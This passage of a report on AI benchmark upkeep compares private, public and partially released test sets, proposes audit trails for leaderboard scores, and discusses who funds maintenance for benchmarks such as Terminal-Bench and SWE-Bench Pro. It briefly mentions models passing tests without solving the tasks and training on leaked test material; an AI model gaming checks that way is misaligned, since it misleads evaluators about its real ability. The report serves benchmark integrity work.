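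Their model is the SAT, an American university admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. HELM, by contrast, publishes almost everything, which makes it easy to check but also makes it easy for test material to end up in models' training data.

Test questions are harder to keep secret with AI models than with students, because an evaluator who tests a commercial model usually has to send every question to the developer's computers, where the developer could store it. A private test set therefore becomes less private each time somebody uses it. Truong and colleagues say maintainers must keep replacing the tasks or limit how often models are tested on them.

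The larger drawback of a private set is that outsiders cannot check the tasks. People found most of the defects in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench because they could read the tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) credits Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, with work that contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs in version 2.1. With a private set, the maintainers would have had to find those faults themselves. Publishing the design alone would not have revealed them, because they were in individual instructions, tests and environments.

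Private benchmarks also require trust in whoever runs them, and a company that also sells training data, such as Scale AI, is harder to trust. Truong and colleagues contrast Scale AI's private leaderboards with the face recognition tests at NIST, the US government's standards institute. NIST keeps its test data secret but has no product in the competition, and its reports cover errors and demographic bias as well as rankings.

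A maintainer can also publish some tasks and hide the rest. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 12 of them defective, and the maintainer publishes 20 chosen at random. There is only about a 6% chance that all 12 defective tasks stay hidden, so outsiders who audit the 20 carefully will probably learn that the benchmark has a problem. They could then ask for an independent review of the other 80. For this to work, the maintainer must choose the sample at random and leave the published tasks out of later scores, since models may train on them.

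Freshly generated tasks avoid memorized answers for a while. Some benchmarks fill in templates with new details for each test, while LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, keeps adding new problems. But new tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones, which complicates comparisons over time, and nobody has yet found their defects. New tasks are also expensive for agent benchmarks. At market prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, replacing all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 would cost about $18,000 to $178,000, possibly not including extra review.

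Partial release seems the best of these options for a benchmark that companies use to make decisions, as long as an independent reviewer can inspect the hidden tasks. For a benchmark used mainly for research, full publication may be worth the contamination, because other researchers can correct and reuse the tasks.

### Audit trails

Maintainers can make a flawed benchmark more useful by telling readers about its flaws. Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would require a published score to come with:

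- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed
- any details that the tests require but the instructions do not mention
- what the maintainers did to limit and check for leaked answers
- how uncertain the score is
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are known to be better than others

The second score would probably help readers most. Readers of OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro audit could not calculate that score, because OpenAI did not list the tasks it judged broken. Publishing the list would have cost very little, since OpenAI had already paid for the reviews.

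Terminal-Bench 2.1 comes close to meeting the proposal. Its maintainers published a breakdown of the repairs by task, and Buchanan and colleagues report how pass rates changed. A reader who doubts a particular repair can look it up and dispute it.

An audit trail covers only the faults that somebody found, and most audits have found false fails more readily than false passes. Having two scores also lets a company choose which to advertise. Ganhotra wants the same rule for developers' internal benchmarks, where readers would at least learn what the developer had checked. But outsiders could not verify the account without seeing some of the tasks, so an internal benchmark would also need an independent auditor.

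### Who pays for upkeep

Maintaining a benchmark costs little compared with training and testing models. At $100 an hour, the 404 hours that engineers spent reviewing complaints about SWE-Bench Pro would cost about $40,000. Neglecting maintenance is expensive. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re), an earlier abstract of the Terminal-Bench study, found that 28.8% of the tokens in failed attempts on the tasks that later needed repair had gone on work that version 2.1 confirmed was solvable.

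Everyone who uses a public benchmark benefits from its upkeep, whether or not they contribute to it, so each user has a reason to leave it to others. Volunteers do much of the work on Terminal-Bench, where more than 100 people contributed or reviewed tasks for version 3.0. According to the call for contributions, contributors were to be listed in order of how many tasks they had placed in the benchmark. That rewards people for writing new tasks but not for repairing old ones.

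The sponsors of version 3.0 include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models it ranks, and Scale AI and Handshake, which sell data to developers. Because several sponsors are rivals, it should be harder for one of them to get a repair that favours only its own model. They have less reason to object to repairs that raise everyone's score. A developer gains when maintainers fix a test that rejects its model's correct solutions, and loses when they fix one that its model passes without solving the task.

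Version 2.1 is not evidence of such a bias. Most of its repairs were to tasks that were unfair to agents, so scores were expected to rise, and the maintainers also made some tests stricter. But maintainers who depend on developers for money and defect reports will probably hear about false fails first.

Public funding could help correct this imbalance. NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute have already helped fund the research by Zhong and colleagues. Beyond grants for single studies, maintainers need a regular budget for running reference solutions, reading passing attempts, and attacking the verifiers again when stronger models appear.
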